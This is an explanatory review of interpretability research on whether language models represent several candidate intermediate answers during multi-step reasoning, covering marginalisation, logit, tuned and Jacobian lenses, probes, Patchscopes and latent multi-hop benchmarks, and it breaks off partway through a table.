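# How language models represent several candidate intermediate answers during multi-step reasoning

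## What does it mean for a model to hold several intermediate answers at once?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Many questions people ask these models take more than one step to answer. To name the currency of the country where a certain writer was born, a model has to get from the writer to the country, and then from the country to its currency. The country is an intermediate answer, because the final answer depends on it but nobody asked for it. The model may never write it down.

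Sometimes the model's information fits several countries. The model could then choose one and work out the currency from that country alone, or it could keep several candidates, each with its own weight, and use them all to work out the currency. Researchers have looked for signs of such parallel processing in models that answer directly, models that write out their reasoning, and models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words.

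Research on this topic often uses one name for three claims: that an observer can read several candidates from the model's internal state, that the model computes with all of them, and that the candidates it does not choose change its output. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to find than evidence for the other two.

### From text to next token

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from this next-token distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

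Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and each layer updates it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and the sequence of hidden states through the layers is called the residual stream. The transformer's attention layers move information between positions, and its multi-layer perceptrons process information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

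At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. By the last layer, it contains a prediction. Multiplying the final hidden state by the fixed unembedding matrix gives each vocabulary token a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Apart from small numerical noise, the same text always gives the same hidden states and probabilities. Randomness enters only when the program draws a token.

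A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Once the model has written an intermediate answer, it can use that text to produce what follows. A model that answers immediately has to find the intermediate answer and use it to reach the final one inside its layers. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between "Dallas" and "Austin" they found active features (internal components that often stand for a recognisable concept) for Texas. When they suppressed these and activated the features for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". They also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so the model reached "Austin" by more than one route.

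Texas was the only candidate in that example. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) describes several ways a model might answer a question about the first letter of a banana's colour. The model might extract "yellow" and take its first letter. It might retrieve the letter as a single fact about bananas, or associate the words "banana", "color" and "letter" with "y". Or the first step might yield yellow, brown and green with different strengths, and the next step might work on all of them at once.

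### Marginalising and committing

Write b for a candidate, p(b) for the probability the model gives it, and p(answer | b) for the probability of a final answer if b is correct. Marginalising means computing

p(answer) = Σ_b p(b) · p(answer | b),

a sum over all the candidates. Committing means taking the most probable candidate, b\*, and computing p(answer) = p(answer | b\*). Whatever the model had on the other candidates drops out.

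Suppose a model gives three countries the following probabilities as the writer's birthplace, and has no doubt about any country's currency.

| Country | Probability | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | franc |
| B | 0.35 | peso |
| C | 0.25 | peso |

A model that commits takes country A and answers "franc", with probability 1. A model that marginalises gets

p(franc) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.40

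p(peso) = 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.60

and answers "peso". The likeliest country has the less likely currency. If the model's probabilities match how often it is right about such things, then over many questions of this kind "peso" is correct 60% of the time and "franc" 40%, so committing has a real cost.

A model can also follow a rule between these two. Suppose it keeps its two most likely countries, drops C and rescales. Country A then has 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, and B has about 0.47, so the answer is "franc" again. This model holds two candidates, but its top answer is the same as if it had committed to A alone.

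The two rules can give different top answers only when no country has a probability above one half. If one does, its currency also has a probability above one half, and both rules rank that currency first. For example, if A has a probability of 0.70, B 0.20 and C 0.10, marginalising gives "franc" 0.70 and "peso" 0.30, while committing gives "franc" 1. B and C change the probabilities but not the top answer. An experimenter who asks only about famous people, for whom the model assigns one birthplace a probability near 1, will therefore learn very little from the top answer about which rule the model follows.

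The sum is also the product of a matrix containing the p(answer | b) and a vector containing the p(b). Shalev and colleagues propose a description of two-step answering of the same form, A2 = Q2 × A1, where A1 lists the activations of the possible intermediate answers, A2 lists those of the possible final answers, and the matrix Q2 depends only on the second step of the question. However, their activations are logits, while the formula above uses probabilities. A good fit would mean that one set of scores predicts the other linearly, which is compatible with marginalising but far from enough to establish it.

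### Where the candidates could be

The claim that a model has a distribution over countries is vague unless we specify where the distribution is. It could be across the texts the model would write if we sampled it many times, within a single hidden state, or spread over several positions and layers, with no one state containing all of it.

Sampled texts are the easiest evidence to examine, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose a model writes a chain of thought that names country A in 40% of runs, B in 35% and C in 25%, then works out the currency from the country it named. If A uses the franc and B and C use the peso, the model will answer "franc" in about 400 of 1,000 runs and "peso" in about 600. A model that marginalised over the three countries within each run would produce the same frequencies. But here, each run uses only one country once the name is written, so the distribution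 describes the set of runs rather than how any one run works out the currency.

Just before the model writes the country's name, the final hidden state encodes all three probabilities, because the logits are computed from it. But this distribution over the next word need not exist any earlier. One run may begin with the writer's family and another with the writer's native language, and each opening may lead almost inevitably to a different country. The 40/35/25 split would then come from randomly sampling the opening words, and no hidden state before that sampling would have to represent a country.

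Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot told to think of an object can generate answers that fit its earlier ones without ever settling on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object. They describe the objects still consistent with the game as existing "in superposition", but add that the phrase doesn't imply that the model explicitly represents them.

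In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it. They then asked whether the number was i, with 200 separate trials for each i. If a model fixes a number beforehand and answers honestly, its probabilities of "Yes" over the ten questions must sum to 1, because "Yes" is the correct answer to exactly one of them. Seven of the models never answered "Yes", so their sum was zero. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, close to the required 1, but its sum was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

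A model that held a weighted distribution over the numbers, and said "Yes" to each in proportion to its weight, would also produce a sum of 1, so the failures count against that arrangement as well as against a single secret number. But the experiment records only answers, so a hidden state could still have contained candidate numbers that did not affect them. In a longer game with 60 possible objects, GPT-4o contradicted itself within 250 questions in 173 of 200 trials. Huang and colleagues suggest that models maintain a diffuse distribution over the objects and prune it as they go. That may be true, but contradictory answers alone do not show that the network contains such a distribution.

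In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT hosted guessing games with a secret five-digit number and contradicted itself in every game. In one game, its first six replies left 73685 as the only possibility. When the guesser tried that number, the only consistent reply was +5, meaning a correct guess, but ChatGPT replied +2. When asked for its number at the end, it still named a valid one in four games.

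A hidden state is in candidate superposition when it carries several candidates with different weights, which researchers can detect only by looking inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a suggestive case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, a readout that translates a hidden state into the words it favours showed "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Lindsey and colleagues found something comparable in poetry, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active as possible rhymes at the line break before the second line of a couplet.

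The candidates could also be held at different positions. Country A might be readable at the writer's surname and country B at the question mark, and a later layer could use attention to draw on both. Each hidden state would then appear to hold a single answer, even though the computation as a whole still included both. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) allows for this by defining the states that matter for reasoning as ones that may extend over layers and positions. This definition makes the hypothesis harder to refute, and it also makes it easier to mistake successive results of one calculation for competing candidates. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 is given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

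### What candidate superposition is not

Interpretability researchers already used the word "superposition" to describe how a network packs many features into the same few dimensions because it represents more concepts than it has neurons. This feature superposition is different from holding several candidate answers. Features such as "French", "question about money" and "end of sentence" can all be true of the same text, whereas candidates are rival values of one quantity, such as the country where a writer was born. A hidden state can pack thousands of features together and still contain only one candidate country.

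A single uncertainty score is not enough either. Entropy, the usual score, is high when probability is spread over many options and zero when one option has all of it. It does not show which options they are, so one cannot calculate that "peso" has probability 0.60 from the entropy of the distribution over countries. The options may not even be candidate answers. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, examined Soft Thinking, a method that feeds the model a weighted average of token vectors at each reasoning step instead of a single written token. They found that high entropy in the model's token predictions tended to reflect uncertainty between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than between rival solutions.

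Scores over final answers also don't reliably show whether a model holds several intermediate answers. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies yes-or-no questions and defines a superposition score as the smaller of the two probabilities, min(p(Yes), p(No)). This score is reasonable for measuring competition between final answers. But suppose a model has to identify a country and then name its currency. If it represents both B and C as candidate countries, and the peso as the currency of both, it has two intermediate answers but puts all its probability on one final answer. Conversely, it can represent a single country and still divide its probability among several currencies.

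Models also process information in parallel when there is no uncertainty about the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that adds 6 and 8 through several small sums at once, including one modulo 5 and one modulo 10, which together identify 14. In the first example, the model needs both "roughly ninety" and "ends in 5", and both are true of 95, whereas countries A and B cannot both be the birthplace. Parallel results that can all be correct together are parts of one answer, and finding them does not show whether the model also holds competing answers.

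### A formal definition, and what it leaves open

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give the most explicit definition. A model reasons in superposition at position i if its hidden state hᵢ^(ℓ) at layer ℓ "encodes in token space a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". They distinguish two ways this can arise. In forced superposition, someone gives the model a weighted average of token embeddings as input. In learned superposition, the mixture emerges from training on a task that rewards exploring several paths at once.

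The definition is useful because it specifies where the candidates are represented and in what format, but it doesn't say how much weight a second candidate needs. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every hidden state qualifies if the definition is read literally, and each experimenter has to choose a threshold. The result also depends on how the state is read. Li and colleagues applied two readouts to the same steps of the same models. One suggested that the models committed to an answer from early on, while the other showed both answers in contention until the last step.

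The word "continuations" also fits intermediate answers only loosely. In the currency question, the intermediate answer is the country, but the continuation is "franc" or "peso". A state with two kinds of bracket as candidates for the next token does satisfy the definition, though neither bracket is an intermediate answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that useful parallel exploration would have to cover whole strategies rather than single tokens. The definition also excludes candidates spread over several positions, because it applies to one position at a time.

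The largest gap in this definition of "reasons in superposition" is that it requires the hidden state to encode a distribution but doesn't require the model to use it. A hidden state with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on the three countries meets the definition whether later layers produce "peso" or "franc". Wang treats readouts as suggestive evidence unless an intervention, a deliberate change to the hidden state, also alters what the model does next, which seems the right standard here.

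## How can candidate answers be read from a hidden state?

A hidden state is a list of numbers without labels such as "France", so a researcher needs a rule that turns the numbers into words or scores to find candidates in it. Existing rules make different assumptions about what happens between the hidden state and the output, and each can show candidates that the model doesn't represent or miss ones that it does.

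### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes the hidden state h_ℓ at any layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one, rescaling it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

The result is the probability each token would have if the model skipped all its remaining layers. At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. At earlier layers, it is a prediction the model never makes, and it can mislead. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may not appear among the top tokens.

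The second failure is common in early layers, because W_U fits the format of the final hidden state and earlier states may be in a different format. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore used the logit lens only on the last ten layers and treated the results only as a sign of what can be decoded.

The tuned lens tries to correct the mismatch by giving each layer its own matrix A_ℓ and constant vector b_ℓ, so that the readout becomes softmax(W_U(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)). Researchers train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make this distribution match the model's final output as closely as possible. Its scores are therefore predictions of the final output from the hidden state at layer ℓ.

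The tuned lens is a poor tool for finding intermediate answers because it is trained to predict the model's final output. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared several lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt where Claude had to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. "Mars" appeared at lower ranks in some layers, if at all. If states that contain Mars usually lead to "red", the lens scores better in training by showing "red" than by showing "Mars", even when the model has not yet worked out the colour. In the first third of the network, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. On the question about a writer's currency, a tuned lens would tend to show currencies where the researcher was looking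 for countries.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to show what a hidden state contributes to the output without predicting the output. The lens is built from a matrix called the Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t. A tiny change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at each position t′, where t′ is t or any later position. Multiplying the change by the Jacobian gives the approximate shift.

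The Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what that particular prompt does with the information. The second step is therefore to average over starting positions t, over the positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

This gives one matrix for each layer. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by the matrix and then treats the result as if it were a final hidden state:

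lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the same as the logit lens. A high score for "Mars" means that a state like this one tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model say "Mars" now or later. So "Mars" can score high even in a run where the model goes on to say only "red".

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how the Jacobian differs from the tuned lens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write. The tuned lens uses regression to predict the final layer from a hidden state, so when that state represents basketball, the prediction includes the associations that later layers will add. The Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the state, which is too small to trigger that further processing.

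The J-lens recovered known intermediates better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried. On multi-hop questions, which most resemble the currency example, it did modestly better than the logit lens. Nanda and two collaborators repeated the tests on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and typing errors but not for poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because they made mistakes or because the model was weaker. Their multi-hop results were hard to interpret because pairs such as France and Paris may share a general direction for Frenchness, so a readout of "France" could partly be a readout of the answer, "Paris".

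Overlap between directions also creates false candidates. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token, and the lens scores a token by the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. Suppose the vectors for "France" and "Belgium" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the hidden state is 5 times the France vector. France scores 5 and Belgium scores 4, even though the Belgium vector was not added to the state.

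Sparse decomposition deals with this by making the tokens compete to explain the state. It looks for a sum

h_ℓ ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0,

where the v's are J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. In the example it gives France a coefficient of 5 and leaves Belgium out. The limit of about 25 comes from measurement: in a typical state, further J-lens vectors improve the fit no more than random directions do. But this doesn't mean that the model holds 25 candidates. The 25 can include the topic, the language and the task, and several tokens can express one idea. There are also more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so many different sums can fit the same state, and the procedure has to pick one. Even then, the J-lens vectors never account for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states, so most of what a state contains is outside the lens's view.

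### What the Jacobian lens prefers to detect

An average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them, and two mathematical analyses have tried to work out what the average measures. In August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compared it with a regression. Let y be the average of the final hidden states at the current and later positions. The best linear prediction of y from h has the slope

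W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

Stein's lemma implies that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals W*. The lens would then show the best linear prediction of the model's expected output over the coming positions. The approximation gets worse further from the output because the network is not linear and the states are not Gaussian. This would explain why the J-lens is so noisy in early layers.

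Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs supplies most of the average. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour, so they mostly concern the next token (the "short horizons" of the title). Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or collect information from many earlier ones (the "sparse concepts"). When they built the lens from only the top 20% of pairs, a score for how widely the correct intermediate answer showed up in Qwen3-8B rose from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks. On multi-hop questions, the score fell from 16.6 to 16.4.

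If the J-lens were equivalent to a regression, we would expect it to skip ahead to the output, as the tuned lens does. The second analysis, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), rejects the Gaussian assumption because hidden states have heavy tails and a few enormous values. This objection looks right. Gurnee and colleagues used the same lemma to justify a "template lens", which averages the hidden states just before the model says a given word, and this lens sometimes skipped to the answer.

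Ostrow and colleagues, writing in October 2026, offer an account that doesn't need Gaussian states. For a direction v of length 1, the strength of the averaged response is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1: ρ_τ(v) is high if the effect is consistent across later token positions, and ρ_c(v) is high if it is consistent across contexts. If a push along v shifts the final state by +1 in half of all contexts and by −1 in the other half, the average size of the effect is 1 but the average shift is 0, so the lens does not detect this direction.

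The lens therefore tends to select directions whose effects grow through the layers, last over many positions and don't depend on context. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a selected direction may account for any share of the variance in the hidden states. Because the lens selects for effects that don't depend on context, it can rank country B above country A even when the state contains more of A. This can happen if B's direction always makes the model more likely to output "B", while the effect of A's direction depends on the question.

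### Why the scores are not probabilities

Nothing in the construction of a lens ensures that its scores can serve as the p(b) in the formula for marginalising, even though they come out of a softmax. For that, a score of 0.40 for country A would have to mean that A has a weight of 0.40 in what the model computes next. Training pushes the final layer's probabilities towards the real frequencies of next tokens, but it doesn't do this for a readout from the middle of the network. J-lens scores also concern what a state disposes the model to say across many contexts, not how likely a country is to be this writer's birthplace.

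The scale of the scores is also arbitrary. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a token's rank in the J-lens depends only on how far the state points along the token's vector, and that softmax preserves this order. The gaps between the probabilities, however, depend on the rescaling step. That step also removes the state vector's length, so a state whose lens-visible content is weak can get the same scores as one whose lens-visible content is strong.

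Applying softmax only to a list of candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose a middle-layer readout gives three countries the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. The top token in the whole vocabulary is "born", with a logit of 8, and the exponentials of all the tokens other than the three countries add up to 10,000.

| Country | Logit | Probability in the full vocabulary | Share within the list |
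|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.20% | 84% |
| B | 1 | 0.03% | 11% |
| C | 0 | 0.01% | 4% |

In the full readout, "born" has a probability of about 30%, and the three countries together have less than 0.25%. Restricting the readout to the three countries gives A a share of 84%, which makes the model seem fairly sure of A while considering two alternatives. If all three logits were 10 lower, A's probability in the full vocabulary would fall to about one in eleven million, but its share of the list would still be 84%. If all three logits were half as large, the order would stay the same but the shares would be 63%, 23% and 14%. A list of countries will produce a distribution like this even for a sentence that has nothing to do with countries.

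Restricting the measurement to a list of candidates does less harm near the output. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) used the logit lens on models that answered A or B when asked whether news was fake. All the large effects were nearly the same whether confidence was measured over the full vocabulary or over the two letters alone. In the middle layers, however, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. It is therefore sensible to report a candidate's full-vocabulary probability or rank alongside its share within a list. Shalev and colleagues' regression avoids this particular problem because it uses the logits themselves.

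### Probes, and results that the model doesn't use

A probe learns its own rule from labelled examples. To read birthplaces, a researcher could collect hidden states from questions about a thousand writers, label each state with the correct country and train

ŷ = softmax(W h + b),

where ŷ contains one probability for each country. This looks like the ideal instrument, because its output is a distribution over exactly the candidates of interest. But the uncertainty in that distribution belongs to the probe. Suppose a layer encodes only that a writer wrote in French, and that 60% of such writers in the training data were born in France and 40% in Belgium. A well-trained probe will output 60% France and 40% Belgium, even though the layer contains no country at all.

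*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes the general problem as the difference between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that is encoded in it. A more complex probe can do more of the computing itself. A standard check is a control task, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains a second probe on them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If the probe predicts writers' randomly assigned countries almost as well as their real ones, it is probably memorising the writers.

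Selectivity would not reveal the problem in the French example, though, because language does predict birthplace and random labels break that link. A better test here is to try the probe on writers whose language suggests the wrong country.

Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the probe's direction w from the hidden state,

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w,

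and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. A clear drop in performance means that the model was using something along that direction. An unchanged result is harder to interpret, since Barez and colleagues note that the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the answer by another route.

A readout can be correct but irrelevant to the task. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, "Spanish" was about equally visible in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the model changed the language it named, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

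### Patchscopes

Patchscopes has a language model describe a hidden state in words. The researcher copies the state h from the original run and inserts it at one position in a second prompt, written to draw out a description. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where h replaces the hidden state at the question mark. The description is f(p[h* ← h]), where f is the model, p is the second prompt and h* is the state that h replaces. If the model continues the pattern with "France", the researcher concludes that h represented France.

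This method allows descriptions of any length, but the model keeps computing after the insertion. Given a state that identifies a writer, it might work out the writer's birthplace in the second run even if it never did so in the first. The inserted state may also be unlike the states that normally occur at that position, which can distort the description. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override what the state contains. If repeated samples name France six times and Belgium four times, that split reflects how the model continues the second prompt, and the original run may not have contained it.

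*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared Patchscopes with the logit lens over 8,864 reasoning steps, checking whether the hidden state already favoured the correct answer. At mid-depth, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. In nearly all the others, only Patchscopes gave the correct answer. The paper attributes this difference to information that the logit lens misses. That may be right, but Patchscopes may also sometimes finish the calculation itself, and agreement rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

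### Longer answers, and where to look

The logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens show only single tokens, but many answers are longer. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a model has to identify a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". The J-lens shows "black" at rank 8, but that token could also have come from "black coffee". This ambiguity is a particular problem for counting candidates, because the United Kingdom and the United States can both appear as "United" and look like one candidate.

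Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens reads candidate answers that span several tokens. It takes promising first tokens from an existing lens, has the model complete them into phrases, derives a vector for each phrase and compares it with the original hidden state. Averaged over five models, it ranked the correct intermediate answer in the top ten on 36.6% of 2,400 questions with multi-token intermediates when built on the J-lens, and on 54.5% when built on the related R-lens. The template lens reached 21.7%. When the correct phrase was added to the options by hand, the rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, so most failures occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase. Its scores measure only similarity of direction, so they are not probabilities.

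Which layer and position are read matters as much as which lens is used. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives meaningful intermediate content from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Its output is mostly noise in earlier layers and shows the next token in later ones. The relevant position may be well before the end of the question. Nanda describes a model retrieving "basketball" at the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", before any question about sport has appeared in the text.

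Searching every layer and position, however, produces chance hits. With fifty layers and twenty positions, there are 1,000 readouts. If a given country has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in the top ten of any readout by accident, and the readouts are independent, it will appear in at least one readout for 63% of prompts. Searching a range of layers also pools candidates that were never present together. In the word-list experiments on Claude, about six unrelated words were visible somewhere in the middle layers, but only one or two in any single layer. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, avoids the problem by using a single layer chosen in advance, two-thirds of the way through the network.

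### Three explanations of several candidates

Even a successful readout can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose the readout from a question about a writer's birthplace shows Peru, Chile and Argentina. The model may be treating them as alternative answers. They could also be words associated with the prompt, for instance because the writer was born in Peru, lived in Chile and set a novel in Argentina. In Nanda's example, "basketball" and "Chicago" are both retrieved facts about Michael Jordan, not competing answers. Or the three names could together represent the category "South American country". The J-lens has no single token for that category, so it may show it as a collection of its members. In the word-list experiments, the readout contained nearly all 80 animals on the list after Claude had read only a few of them.

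Two prompts that use the same words in different roles can distinguish candidate answers from associated words. In one, Ana was born in Peru or Chile and later lived in Argentina. In the other, she was born in Peru or Argentina and later lived in Chile. Both end with a question about the currency of her birthplace. If the readout shows candidate answers, Chile should be strong for the first prompt and weak for the second, and Argentina should show the opposite pattern. If it shows associated words, both countries should appear in the readout for both prompts.

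Telling real alternatives from a category code requires changing the evidence within the category. One prompt could include three records of Ana's birth, two giving Peru and one giving Chile, and a second prompt could reverse those counts. If the hidden state holds real alternatives, their strengths should follow the records, and Bolivia, which no record mentions, should stay low. If it holds a code for "South American country", that code should barely change between the prompts, and Bolivia should appear with the other countries. The character-counting case, in which "forty" appeared with 39, 41 and 43, is ambiguous in the same way. The neighbouring numbers may be rival counts, or they may together express a single estimate of about forty.

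Word associations and a category code differ in which other words they add to the readout. Associations should add words from outside the category, such as "Andes" or "novel", but not countries with no link to the prompt. A category code should add such countries, for example Suriname, but not "Andes".

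## Does a model that answers without written steps activate several intermediate answers?

A model asked for the currency of a writer's country may not need to work out the country. If the writer's name and the currency often appeared together in its training text, it can link the two directly. It can consider several candidate countries only if it works out a country at all. The first studies of two-step questions therefore looked for only the correct intermediate answer.

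*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. The study tested whether describing Wonder indirectly made the model recall him internally, and whether stronger recall made the model use its stored information about his mother. For some types of question, it found both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models did better on that step but not on the second.

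In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-step queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" even without the word "Imagine" or without the words "the performer of", they dropped the query, because the model could be taking a shortcut. They then applied Patchscopes, which has a model describe a hidden state in words, to six models. For queries the models got right, the researchers could read the intermediate answer (here, "John Lennon" at the word "Imagine") in 46% to 75% of cases, and the final answer ("Yoko Ono" at the last token) in 71% to 86%. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9.

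The intermediate answer was also readable in 41% to 78% of the queries that models got wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own, so finding it is evidently not enough to get the final answer right. But both studies checked only for the correct intermediate answer, so a hidden state that favoured Lennon and also gave some weight to McCartney would have counted the same as one containing only Lennon.

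### How many steps current models can manage

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (January 2026) tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

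| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question. These add no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and instead marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

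Later in 2026, newer models completed more reasoning steps without writing them out. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning tokens. For one prompt, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birth city, Astra fell to 20%. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The test is informal and uses few prompts, but the gap between the two models is large.

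A broader measure is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, up to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. According to Subramani, earlier models seemed able to do tasks that take a person two or three minutes, and the first indications for Astra were about 30 minutes.

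Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the improvement. A looped model sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once, which gives it more chances to retrieve a fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from small models trained on invented facts. An ordinary eight-layer model had learned all the individual facts but failed on two-step questions when the second fact had never been used as a second step in training. Looping substantially improved performance on these questions.

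Smaller pretrained models still struggle to combine two facts without written steps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models the birth years of three people, along with three statements that each matched another person's birth year to one of theirs. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year, the models had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models performed at chance when they had to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, even though they recalled each fact perfectly. The main study of multiple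 candidates used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, a size at which two-step answering is unreliable.

### The claim of distributional reasoning

In June 2024, Shalev and colleagues made the first direct claim that models activate several intermediate answers and work on all of them, a process they called distributional reasoning. They tested Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 6,547 prompts about celebrities, divided into 14 question types. Each prompt asked for an attribute of the celebrity's birthplace, such as its capital, currency or name in Russian. The prompts ended with words like "The calling code is +", so that the next token should be the answer.

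They used the logit lens to record the logits of 117 countries at every layer. For each question type, they then fitted a linear regression to predict the final-layer logits of the possible answers from these country logits, and tested it on prompts not used in the fitting. The regression's coefficients form the matrix Q2 in the equation A2 = Q2 × A1.

In their example about the first letter of a banana's colour, A1 contains colours and A2 contains letters. An idealised Q2 would look like this:

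| | yellow | brown | green | black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
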